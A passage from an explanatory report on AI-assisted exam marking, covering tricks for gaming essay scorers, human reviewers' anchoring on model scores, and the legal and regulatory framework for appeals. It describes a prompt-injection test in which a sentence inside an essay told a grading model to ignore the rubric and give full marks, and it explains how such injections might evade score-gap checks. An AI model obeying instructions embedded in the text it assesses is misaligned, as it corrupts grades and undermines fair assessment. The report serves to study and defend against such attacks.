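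A model trained on the same markers' scores may repeat their bias rather than expose it. A language model working only from a rubric depends less on those markers, though the studies above suggest it may have its own biases.

Even a biased model can help find a marker who treats a group differently. Suppose the model scores one group half a point above the human markers on average, but a full point above one marker. If the software assigns answers to markers at random, the model's bias affects all of them equally, so that marker is probably half a point harsher than colleagues on that group. The examining body should also check the marker's scores for other groups, in case the marker is harsh with everyone.

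### Nonsense essays and memorised paragraphs

Coaching schools that teach candidates to recite generic paragraphs are also gaming the test, whether or not they intend to fool a machine. In 2001, ETS researchers reported a direct attempt to trick e-rater. According to Wendler and Bridgeman's collection, the researchers told 27 people, including students, linguistics professors and ETS writing specialists, how the program worked. The participants then wrote 63 essays, most of them meant to get a higher or lower score than they deserved.

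Writers could easily get e-rater to score an essay too high. Of 30 essays written for that purpose, e-rater scored 26 higher than two human readers did, three of them by at least three points on a six-point scale. The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Other essays rambled or used faulty logic but kept the relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. Only 10 of the 24 essays meant to score too low did so, which is some reassurance for people who fear that a machine will miss unconventional talent.

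Comparing the model's score with a human score on the same answer exposes most such tricks. The model scored 20 of the 26 inflated essays at least a point above the average human score, so a half-point threshold would have caught them. If the final score were the average of the model and human scores, the other six would have gained a quarter of a point each. If the model were used only as a check, none of the 26 would have gained anything unless a flag led a second reader to give a higher score.

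ETS later added filters for repetition, irrelevant text and unusual length. In tests on GRE essays, the filters caught 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that people had scored zero. ETS also developed software to find passages that closely match another candidate's text. Repeated paragraphs may be less effective against a language model, but OpRaise's finding on length and vocabulary suggests that padding could still raise scores.

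Another risk is that candidates submit text written by a language model. Karjus and colleagues turned the Estonian rubric into writing advice and had GPT-4.1 use it to produce 20 twelfth-grade essays. The same model, marking under its harsher instructions, gave 19 of them the full 27 points and one 26 points, compared with an average of 18.2 for real pupils. The difference shows how much a candidate could gain by submitting a generated essay, but no person marked these essays, so the result doesn't show whether the model overrated them.

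### Instructions hidden in answers

Language models follow written instructions, so a candidate can try to raise their score by putting an instruction in the answer. This is called prompt injection, and older scoring engines were not vulnerable to it. Karjus and colleagues tested it on 100 ninth-grade essays by adding one sentence that told GPT-4.1 to ignore the rubric and award full marks. Every essay's score rose, by between 2 and 16 points out of 27. The average gain was 6.43 points, which would be about 70% of the gap between the average original score and full marks if the essays were typical of the year group.

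The test used one model, and its instructions contained no protection against such attacks. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) also found that these attacks can manipulate AI grades. It tested several simple defences and warned that new kinds of attack keep appearing.

Karjus and colleagues expect that a human in the loop would probably catch an injection, but did not test this. A marker who reads the essay should notice an instruction to give full marks, but can't see text that the software passes to the model without displaying, such as white lettering in an uploaded file. The examining body can prevent this by giving the model only the text that the marker sees.

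The gap between the scores is a less reliable safeguard. GPT-4.1 already scored ninth-grade essays 1.71 points higher than humans did, so an average injection would put its score about 8.1 points above the human one. That is almost exactly Estonia's 30% threshold, so about half of the altered essays might raise no flag. Correcting the model's leniency first would reduce the gap to about 6.4 points, and more of the altered essays would go unflagged. If the final grade were the average of the two scores, each of those essays would then gain about three points.

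A second program that cannot follow instructions can help catch essays that tell the language model what score to give. The statistical tools in the Estonian study only count features such as punctuation corrections, so an instruction to give full marks has almost no effect on their results. If the language model gives 3 out of 3 for punctuation but the tool finds a dozen missing commas, a person should read the essay.

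When the model's score is only a check on the human score, a prompt injection can't directly raise the mark. But like a lenient model, it makes generous human scores more likely to stand than harsh ones. When people review only the exceptions, the inflated score becomes the mark unless something sends the essay to a person. A 10% random sample would miss nine in ten of the injections that raised no other flag.

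## Whether a reviewer who has seen the model's score still judges independently

Suppose a marker would have given an essay a 3 without seeing the model's score, but sees the model's proposed 4 and gives it a 4. The two scores match, so the software doesn't flag the essay, and anyone who checks the log later will see only that the marker and the model agreed.

The model's score of 4 may have anchored the marker, who read the whole essay with that score in mind and so found a borderline paragraph good enough. Or the marker may have shown automation bias by accepting the 4 without much checking. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) describes automation bias as excessive dependence on a system even when it is wrong, and the EU's AI Act mentions it by name. A conscientious marker can avoid automation bias and still be anchored by the model's score.

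### How anchoring hides disagreement

Suppose a marker would have given a score of *H* but moves a share *w* of the way towards the model's score *M*. The recorded human score *H′* and its gap from the model's score are then

$$H' = (1-w)H + wM, \qquad M - H' = (1-w)(M - H)$$

The table applies this to the invented example with independent errors of equal size and a one-point threshold.

| How far the marker moves | Answers flagged | QWK between human and model | Standard deviation of the marker's error |
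|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 24% | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| A quarter of the way | 12% | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Halfway | 1.8% | 0.93 | 0.42 |

When a marker moves halfway toward the model's score, the marks become more accurate because each is the average of two equally good scores. But almost no disagreements are flagged, and the rise in quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) doesn't show how well the marker and the model would agree if they worked separately.

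A marker who moves toward a model score they have already seen is in effect averaging the two scores, but without the safeguard of comparing independent scores first. Suppose the model overrates an essay by two points and the marker, working alone, would have scored it correctly. If the two scores are given independently before being averaged, the two-point gap raises a flag, and under the GRE's rule the model's score no longer counts. If the marker sees the model's score first and moves halfway toward it, the marker's score is one point too high, and the remaining one-point gap raises no flag.

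### Three orders of display

An examining body can show the marker the model's score before the marker decides, after the marker has locked a score, or never. The times below assume that a full reading takes four minutes, that reconsidering a flagged score takes two minutes, and that the model's and marker's scores differ by more than a point on 239 of 1,000 answers, as in the example.

| Order | Human time per 1,000 answers | What the agreement figure means |
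|---|---|---|
| Model's score first | 67 hours, or less if markers rely on the proposed score | How often markers accept what they see |
| Human score locked, then the model's revealed | 75 hours | Independent agreement, if it comes from the locked scores |
| Both blind, with a third person settling flags | 83 hours | Independent agreement |

The marker's first reading can be shorter only if the marker sees the model's score beforehand and relies on it.

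*The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* suggests holding the AI's decision back until the end to limit anchoring and automation bias. Jisc's parallel marking does this with the teacher's notes. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a university course in autumn 2025 where a browser extension showed 11 teaching assistants AI-drafted feedback only after they had finished grading. The drafts could therefore influence their comments but not the original grade.

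Locking the marker's score before showing the model's also records how far each marker moves. If a marker locks a 3, sees the model's 4 and changes to 4, the log has all three numbers. The marker may have corrected a mistake, perhaps because the model's reason pointed to a paragraph they had overlooked, or may have deferred to the model. Since the same person settles the difference, nobody else checks which it was. A marker who sees the model's score after every essay may also learn what the model tends to give and start giving similar scores before seeing the model's.

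Blind marking avoids both problems but needs another qualified person to adjudicate. The adjudicator should also score the answer before seeing the other two scores, to avoid being anchored by them. *Beyond human subjectivity and error* (2024) proposes a stricter version in which a model regrades a marker's exams in the background and nobody sees an individual AI grade. If the two sets of grades differ too much on average, the system sends an alert and another person reviews them. Comparing averages would catch a consistently harsh marker but could not identify a single wrong mark.

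The model should not see the human score either. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave models an earlier judge's score, picked at random from below the pass level, before they scored a text. The paper concludes that earlier scores compromise a model's independence. In the main comparison, it also told the models that the text was a revision, so the earlier score may not explain the whole effect.

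### Teaching assistants with and without the model's judgements

Few published experiments randomly vary whether graders see a model's score, and trials that vary when they see it are even harder to find. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is a useful starting point, as its human graders never saw the model's score. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and OpenAI's o3-mini each independently graded 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question from an American computer science course. The table shows how often they chose the same rubric level.

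| Pair | Solution quality | Writing quality | Solution quality, last part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate and undergraduate assistants | 87% | 95% | 93% |
| Graduate assistants and model | 67% | 82% | 33% |
| Undergraduate assistants and model | 63% | 79% | 33% |

When the model and the assistants differed, the model had often found a real mistake but penalised it more heavily. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different method from the instructor's.

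The study gives a baseline for detecting anchoring, although it doesn't measure it. If the course used the model's grades as drafts, graduate assistants who judged as they did in the study would change about 49 of the 150 solution-quality scores. If they changed only 10, the most likely reason would be that they had seen the drafts. The baseline is imprecise because the 67% agreement rate comes from 30 students and has a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 83%.

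In the economics trial by Lu and colleagues, the 11 teaching assistants saw the model's judgements for about half the essays. The tool left the score boxes empty but showed whether the model thought the essay met each criterion, so their marking was not blind. The assistants' final judgements matched the model's 88.7% of the time. A separate expert, who judged 60 of the essays on 35 criteria each, matched the model 84.6% of the time. So on a typical essay, the assistants rejected about four of the model's 35 judgements, and the expert disagreed with about five.

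That difference suggests that the assistants weren't accepting all of the model's judgements, though some anchoring is still possible. It is weak evidence either way, because one expert may apply a different standard from the 11 assistants. A better test would measure how often the assistants agreed with the model on the essays they marked without seeing its judgements.

The assistants' scores were also more consistent with each other when they saw the model's judgements. Lu and colleagues found that the suggestions helped assistants understand the rubric, which would improve consistency for a good reason. But if two markers each move halfway towards the same number, the gap between them halves whether or not the number is right. Marking took about as long with the model's help as without it.

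### Deliberately wrong scores in Greece

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers would correct a score that was plainly wrong. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one student exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a recommended mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, whose exercise had four correct answers, and 2 for the others, whose exercise had one. The researchers chose the 5 themselves but told each teacher, at random, that it came from either a colleague or an AI system.

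The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' own marks were from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Recommended mark | Fair mark | Average error, "colleague" | Average error, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 5, too generous | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Goulas and colleagues report that the error on the harsh mark was 22% larger when teachers thought the mark came from an AI, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. For the generous mark, the AI label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out an effect as large as the one for the harsh mark.

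The label matters less than the size of the errors that remained under both. The teachers had the correct answers in front of them, but their marks were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average. Under both labels, the generous marks stayed further from the fair mark than the harsh ones did. So an examining body shouldn't conclude that reviewers will reliably correct generous AI scores, even though the study's main finding concerns harsh ones.

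Goulas and colleagues describe the teachers as anchoring strongly on the recommendation. The experiment can't measure how strongly, because every teacher saw a recommended mark, and some might have given a weak exercise more than 2 without one. The trial also gives no marking times, and real essays don't come with a list of what is correct.

The teachers said they distrusted AI but still accepted its harsh grading mistakes. Megalokonomou told PsyPost that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant" (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). The researchers think a harsh mark made the AI seem competent, so teachers deferred to it. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the teachers still rated the AI's ability below the colleague's when the mark was harsh.

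An older experiment, *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), had a more encouraging result. When experts marked essays with the help of a language model's scores and explanations, their average QWK rose from 0.71 to 0.77, while the system alone reached 0.73. Novice markers also improved, and the experts said that marking took them less time. Such a gain would be expected if markers combined two imperfect judgements, so it is compatible with anchoring, and it doesn't show that they would have caught the system's serious mistakes.

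Two registered trials include the comparison group that the Greek experiment lacked. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), the same three researchers planned to give about 1,500 teachers no AI grade, an AI grade, or an AI grade with a short rationale, and to make some of the AI grades wrong. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) planned a trial in which 3,000 teachers would mark a real student's script. A third would get no AI, a third an ordinary chatbot, and a third an assistant set to give either fair or harsh guidance. Neither trial's registry entry includes results.

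Neither design varies when the teacher sees the model's score. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied the timing of access to a language model in an essay-writing experiment. Participants had access early, late, throughout or not at all, and either enough time or too little. A similar grading experiment could test whether locking the human score before showing the model's still helps when markers are in a hurry.

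### Reviewers who ignore good advice

Reviewers can also give a proposed score too little weight, and some of the better evidence for this comes from medicine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment that showing professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, which can lead someone to count the same evidence twice.

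A marker who would give an essay a 3 may keep that score even when the model's score of 4 is right. A marker may also treat a matching score from the model as confirmation when the essay's polished language has inflated both scores.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid such mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and only rarely to a person with AI help. In grading, that favours the exceptions arrangement over the approval arrangement. Another option is to have the marker and the model score the work independently, then average the two scores by formula. The model's score then has the same weight every time, whoever the marker is.

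How much a reviewer should defer to the model depends on how good the model is. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, medical teachers classified exam questions by the kind of thinking they required. The teachers tended to follow suggestions from a model that was 95% accurate, and their own classifications became more accurate. Following the model in the proof course as readily would do harm, because it matched graduate assistants on only a third of the scores for the last part.

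Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, used a design that can measure both kinds of mistake. They asked 372 Danish doctors to make decisions about urinary infections before and after seeing a test result, which they randomly labelled as an AI prediction or an ordinary dipstick test. Examining bodies could do the same with essays whose marks a senior panel has already settled, to measure how far each marker's score moved and whether it moved closer to the panel's.

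### Showing reasons, requiring reasons and planting errors

One proposed remedy is to show the marker the model's reasons but not its score. Teachers may lose little without the score, since in the school pilot described in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, they valued the model's written comments even when they doubted its scores. Mahinpei and colleagues also recommend keeping grading and feedback separate. They had 13 other assistants rank anonymous feedback on the proofs. Where both human graders had written feedback, the model's came first in 28 of 81 rankings, more often than any other option.

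Hiding the model's score from the reviewer works only if the model's stated reasons don't reveal it. On the Estonian criterion for source texts, the comment "example present, source cited, own thoughts added" reveals a score of 3 as clearly as showing the number would. The software could highlight relevant passages without comment, but the reviewer might then skim the rest of the essay.

The model's stated reasons for a score may also mislead the reviewer. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Joanna Williamson cites warnings from researchers that these reasons may not reflect how the model produced the score. They may instead justify a decision that was based on something irrelevant. A marker can check whether the essay contains the sentence that the model quotes, but not whether that sentence determined the score.

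Another remedy is to require reviewers to give a reason for accepting a score. If the software asks for a reason only when they change a score, accepting is easier. Asking every time removes that difference, but at 20 seconds per criterion, a rubric with nine criteria adds three minutes per essay, or 50 hours per thousand essays. It also achieves little if reviewers can copy the model's reason. A stronger version would make them select the passage that earns the score before they see the passage the model chose.

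Examining bodies can also plant answers that already have a settled mark and attach a wrong proposed score to some of them. English boards already put answers with settled marks in examiners' queues, and could use these. The Greek results suggest planting both harsh and generous errors. Some errors should be small, because a reviewer who notices a three-point error may miss a one-point error. Some planted answers should have correct proposed scores, to catch reviewers who change good ones.

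A few planted answers give only a rough estimate of how often an individual reviewer corrects errors. A reviewer who corrects 18 out of 20 planted errors has a 90% success rate, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The examining body would need to pool results across reviewers or collect them over several sessions. Evidence on how well planting errors or requiring reviewers to give reasons works in AI-assisted grading is hard to find.

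Warning people that the AI makes mistakes takes little effort, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested this on a classification task outside education. Of the participants who were warned, 93% later said they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of the others. The study concludes that warnings reduce how much of an AI's bias people adopt. Participants who accepted more of the biased advice also tended to rate the AI as more helpful, so asking reviewers whether they find the proposed scores useful is a poor way to find out whether they are checking them.

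### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the share of proposed scores that reviewers change. It is easy to monitor, but reviewers who work very differently can have the same rate. In this invented example, each reviewer checks 1,000 proposed scores.

| Reviewer | Proposed scores that are wrong | Wrong scores corrected | Correct scores made wrong | Override rate | Wrong final marks |
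|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good model | 50 | 45 | 5 | 5% | 10 |
| Careless, with a weak model | 200 | 40 | 10 | 5% | 170 |
| Careful, with a weak model | 200 | 180 | 20 | 20% | 40 |
| Distrustful, with a good model | 50 | 10 | 190 | 20% | 230 |

An override rate of 5% coincides with the fewest wrong marks in one case and with 170 wrong marks in another. Setting a target for the rate would make things worse, because reviewers told to override at least 10% of scores could meet the target by changing correct ones.

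The rate at which a reviewer changes the model's scores is more informative if the software hides the score on a random tenth of the answers. Suppose a reviewer differs from the model on 33% of those answers but changes only 5% of the visible scores. If the two sets of answers are alike, seeing the score is affecting the reviewer's decisions. If the reviewer also changes about 33% of the visible scores, it probably isn't. This takes little extra time, because the reviewer has to read every answer anyway.

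Neither figure shows whether the influence makes the marks better or worse. To find out, a panel has to mark some answers from both sets without seeing any earlier score, and compare its marks with the reviewer's. Williamson recommends this broader monitoring of the human and AI contributions and how well they work together.

Marking times provide a simpler check on automation bias. At about 250 words a minute, a 400-word essay takes more than a minute and a half to read, so a reviewer who approves its score after ten seconds has not read it. Three minutes is long enough to read the essay, but the reviewer may have just left it open on the screen.

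## Who answers for the mark: regulators, data-protection law and appeals

An examining body that relies on a human reviewer may have to show that the reviewer judged the work. In England, the exam regulator requires a person to do the marking. The EU's AI Act regulates software according to its purpose. Data-protection law restricts important decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

### England: an assessor is a person

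In September 2023, Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations, the bodies that offer regulated qualifications, to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. This is partly because Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", as quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023). A model is not a person, so it cannot mark alone or be the only reviewer of a disputed mark. Gateway, itself an awarding organisation, also applies the ban to work that schools and colleges mark for its qualifications.

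In a later policy paper, Ofqual (2024) added that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marking unfair. Ofqual does not classify software as AI if it applies a marking grid set by human experts, which allows machine marking of multiple-choice questions. Examiners still mark all written GCSE and A-level exams, according to the government guidance *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026).

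A ban on AI as the sole marker does not settle how much a person has to do. In her January 2026 working paper for Ofqual, Williamson writes at one point that AI as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply. On that wording, the approval arrangement might break the rules even if a person approved every score. Elsewhere she mentions only a sole marker, and she treats how much human involvement is needed as an unsettled question. The table lists her main concerns. The last column is an interpretation of Ofqual's published wording, which does not specify whether each arrangement is allowed.

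| Arrangement | Concerns in the working paper | Likely position in England |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Reviewers must be able to weigh a human score against a model's; some groups may be flagged more often | Allowed, and Ofqual supports work on it |
| Averaging | Someone must be clearly accountable for the combined mark | Unclear, because the model supplies part of the mark |
| Exceptions | People and the model would in practice apply slightly different criteria | Barred for answers that no person marks |
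| Approval | No efficiency gain if a person reviews everything; anchoring or uncritical review | Unclear, and barred if the model counts as the primary marker |

Williamson also cites a legal argument that a model is the decision-maker whenever a person passes on its output without challenging it, for example because an employer has told them to. On that view, a reviewer who approves an essay's mark after ten seconds has let the model mark alone, even if the log names the reviewer as the marker.

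She adapted her tests for using AI from guidelines by two international testing organisations. An exam board should explain why it wants the system and show that it suits what the exam measures. It should then evaluate the marks that people and software produce together, compare marking quality with and without the AI, and have a procedure for handling errors. The more the model affects the result, the stronger the evidence has to be, so an AI that only checks human marking needs less evidence than one that marks alone.

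Meeting these tests would be expensive in England, where exam boards write new papers for each session and almost never try out the questions beforehand. Some researchers whom Williamson cites recommend testing an automated marker on every new exam.

Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, supports using AI to check examiners. According to the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation* (2026), he told MPs in January that AI could detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking but was not ready to mark alone, partly because it still makes mistakes. Dyson's *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (2026) reports on a speech Bauckham prepared for July, in which he credits AI with already cutting costs and increasing accuracy in the qualifications system. He also warns that AI reflects biases and can go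 beyond the rules people set when it meets a case they did not foresee.

Neither statement gives an error rate or compares AI with human examiners, who also make mistakes. The statements explain Ofqual's caution but are not evidence of how well current models mark.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the systems that normally count as high-risk, including those intended to "evaluate learning outcomes" at any level of education. Software that supplies all or part of a mark fits that description, so the averaging, exceptions and approval arrangements would all normally be high-risk.

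The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, has to manage its risks, test its accuracy, document how it works and build in logging. Under Article 14, the provider also has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or ignore its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell the people affected that it is using the system.

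If an examining body sets up a general-purpose chatbot to mark exams, Article 25 can make it a provider, responsible for the developer's duties as well as its own.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to mark or approve every answer. It requires confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems. A grading system in which people review only flagged answers could therefore comply if its overseers had real power to find and reverse wrong marks. Karjus and colleagues consider a human final decision necessary under European law, a view that data-protection law supports better than Article 14 does.

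The high-risk duties for education apply from 2 December 2027. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. The first summer exams marked after the new date will be those of 2028.

### The exemption for checking a human mark

A check arrangement might avoid these duties. Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list if they pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. One exemption covers systems intended to detect decision-making patterns or deviations from earlier patterns. Such a system must not be meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review".

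Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the example of a system that checks after marking whether a teacher has departed from their own grading pattern, in order to flag possible inconsistencies.

A check arrangement fits the exemption well, provided the marker finishes before the model's score appears and a person resolves every flag. If the marker saw the model's score first, the exemption would not apply, because there would be no completed human assessment for the model to check.

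It is less clear that the software does the right kind of checking. Suppose a teacher has given 3 points to 15 essays that cite a source properly and then gives 1 point to a similar essay. A program that detects the change compares the score with the teacher's own earlier ones, as in the recital. A language model that applies the rubric to the essay and proposes a 3 makes a new assessment of the essay, and its score may differ from the teacher's even if the teacher has been consistent.

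The Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends. If the supplier sells the same product for awarding marks, an examining body would struggle to argue that the text also covers detecting "decision-making patterns" in general and that the model changes nothing until a person has looked.

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, so it cannot use the exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data-protection law, where the term means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. Scoring an essay arguably evaluates the candidate's knowledge and reasoning. If that is profiling, few models that read and score answers could use the exemption.

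The recital, however, presents checking a teacher's grading pattern as exempt, even though this evaluates how the teacher works, which is close to the definition's own example. One way to reconcile the two is to say that checking particular decisions does not amount to evaluating the person who made them. An examining body could then argue that scoring one anonymous answer does not profile the candidate either.

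That argument is plausible, but a cautious examining body would plan for the high-risk duties if its model scores answers. It would have a stronger claim to the exemption if the software looked only for odd patterns in the marks. Even then, using the flags to rate examiners could fall under another Annex III entry, for systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

A tool that proposes a score before the marker decides has an even weaker claim to exemption. Article 6(3) also exempts purely preparatory tasks, and the recital's examples include indexing, searching and translating documents. Finding the passages relevant to a criterion might qualify, but proposing the mark goes well beyond preparation.

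### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already applies to AI-assisted grading. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

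An exam result that decides graduation or university entry probably has a significant enough effect to fall under the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions. European data-protection authorities gave university admission as an example of such an effect in guidelines they adopted in 2018. They also warned against token oversight and said the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

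Article 22 is the biggest obstacle to the exceptions arrangement. If a model alone marked a candidate's whole exam, the examining body would need to rely on one of Article 22's own exceptions, most likely a law authorising automated marking. Many candidates would have some answers marked by people and others by the model, and Article 22 does not specify how much human marking would take the overall result outside its scope.

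In the check arrangement, a person decides every mark. In the averaging arrangement, a formula produces the final mark, but the decision is probably not solely automated because a person has judged every answer. In the approval arrangement, whether the decision is solely automated depends on what the reviewer does, and an EU judgment about credit scores is relevant to that question.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. In this case, lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

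The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender could not explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

A marking company that sends proposed scores to an examining body could be in a similar position to SCHUFA if reviewers almost always accept those scores. The comparison is imperfect because the SCHUFA ruling concerned contracts and a score passed between separate organisations. A high acceptance rate would not prove that reviewers rely heavily on the proposed scores, but planting errors in the scores could reveal whether they do.

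### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but new rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 in February 2026. They largely confine the old restrictions to significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. For other significant decisions, an organisation can rely on software alone if it informs the person and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

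A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what is meaningful. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment, but it does not bind them.

The change makes little practical difference for GCSEs and A levels, because Ofqual still bars what data-protection law might allow. It matters more for university degrees, which Ofqual does not regulate. A university would still have to be careful with personal writing, since the stricter rules might apply to an essay about a student's own illness.

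### What a candidate may see

A candidate who wants to challenge a mark may ask for the model's score and the reasons for it. In a 2017 case brought by Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. The same reasoning very likely covers a model's score and comments. UK law exempts the answers from access requests but not the marks and comments, although an examining body can delay its reply until after the results are announced.

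A candidate might therefore obtain the model's score even if it was used only to check the human mark. Disclosure could expose a mistake, but a higher model score alone is weak grounds for an appeal. In the invented example with independent errors, 761 of 1,000 answers are not flagged, and the model scores about half of those higher than the marker does. About 380 candidates could then cite a higher model score, although most of their marks contain no serious error.

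EU law requires more explanation when a decision is solely automated, and the organisation must then give meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 judgment about another credit score, the Court of Justice ruled that the organisation must clearly explain the procedure and principles actually applied, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. For high-risk systems, Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

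The comment a language model writes beside its score may not meet that standard, because it may not reflect how the model produced the score. Bauckham (2026) argues in *Ofqual boss* that even a technically perfect marking system fails if people don't understand how it works or who is responsible for its errors.

Human examiners cannot fully explain their judgements either. Williamson reports that Zerilli and colleagues argue, for this reason, that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure replies that institutions exist partly to correct for the limits of individual reasoning. Examiners are trained and monitored, and senior colleagues can review their marks. Maclure's reply is a good reason to judge the whole marking process and not only the model, but an examining body could build similar safeguards around a model too.

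### When the first marker was a model

Bauckham told MPs that candidates should be able to ask a different human being to look at their work. He added that if a person finds that a model wrongly withheld a mark from one candidate, the same error may have affected every other candidate the model marked, including those who never asked for a review.

According to Williamson, if the examining body can explain an error in the model's marking, it can re-mark only the affected answers, though people and the model may then apply slightly different standards. If it cannot explain the error, it may have to consider having people re-mark everything. A harsh examiner also affects many candidates, but only those whose scripts that examiner marked.

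A model can repeat an error across many answers, but once staff understand the fault, they can search every answer for it. This is rarely possible with one examiner's lapse of attention. Staff need a complete log for the search and enough experienced examiners to carry out the reviews. Williamson warns that widespread automated marking could reduce the number of such examiners.

The standard for changing a mark is another difficulty. Under Ofqual's rules for GCSEs and A levels, a reviewer corrects errors, including unreasonable uses of academic judgement, but does not replace one reasonable mark with another. If an examiner gives an answer 18 and the reviewer would have given it 17, the mark stays at 18. That restraint makes sense between two qualified people, but if a model gave the 18, there is no first examiner's judgement for the reviewer to respect.

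On appeal, the reviewer could mark the answer afresh, which would give candidates who appeal a second chance that others don't get. The reviewer could instead leave any mark that a reasonable examiner might have given, which would treat a model's output like an expert's opinion. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) acknowledges that much more work is needed to agree on how reviews of AI-marked exams would operate. An appeal could still go to a person under either rule, but as with rescoring in Texas, a different second score would not by itself show that the first was wrong.

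### Academic judgement at universities

University students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but a 2004 law prevents it from considering matters of academic judgement. Courts are also unwilling to decide what mark a student deserves. In Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), Jim Dickinson argues that universities could lose this protection if they let models propose marks.

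The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. Dickinson points out that a decision does not qualify just because an academic made it. Students cannot dispute academic judgement, but this protection assumes that an expert looked at the work and formed a view. A student can still dispute whether that happened, and the OIA can examine who or what decided the mark because that is a question of fact.

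He doubts that an academic's signature at the end solves the problem. The university saves little time if the academic properly rethinks the mark, but otherwise the mark is no longer the academic's judgement. This dilemma is real for the score, though less so for comments.

Universities can reasonably argue that the mark an essay deserves is an academic question, however the first mark was produced. The OIA could therefore criticise the process and recommend that the essay be marked again, without choosing the mark itself. A university could also argue that its experts wrote the rubric, tested the model and approved the result.

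Williamson's account of marking partly supports that last argument, but mainly for simple questions. Experts exercise their judgement on multiple-choice tests when they write the questions and the answer key, but much of the judgement on long essays happens during marking, so expert work on the rubric cannot replace it.

In a case Wonkhe describes, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the university denied it. The OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of how they marked the dissertation than to an AI-detection tool. If the university had openly used a model, the marker would have had to explain what they did with its proposed score.

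Dickinson is right that using a model gives students a new question to ask, but his headline overstates what universities could lose. Outsiders probably still couldn't choose the mark. A university could, however, lose a complaint about whether an academic had judged the work at all. A marker who had recorded a score before seeing the model's would be best placed to answer that complaint.
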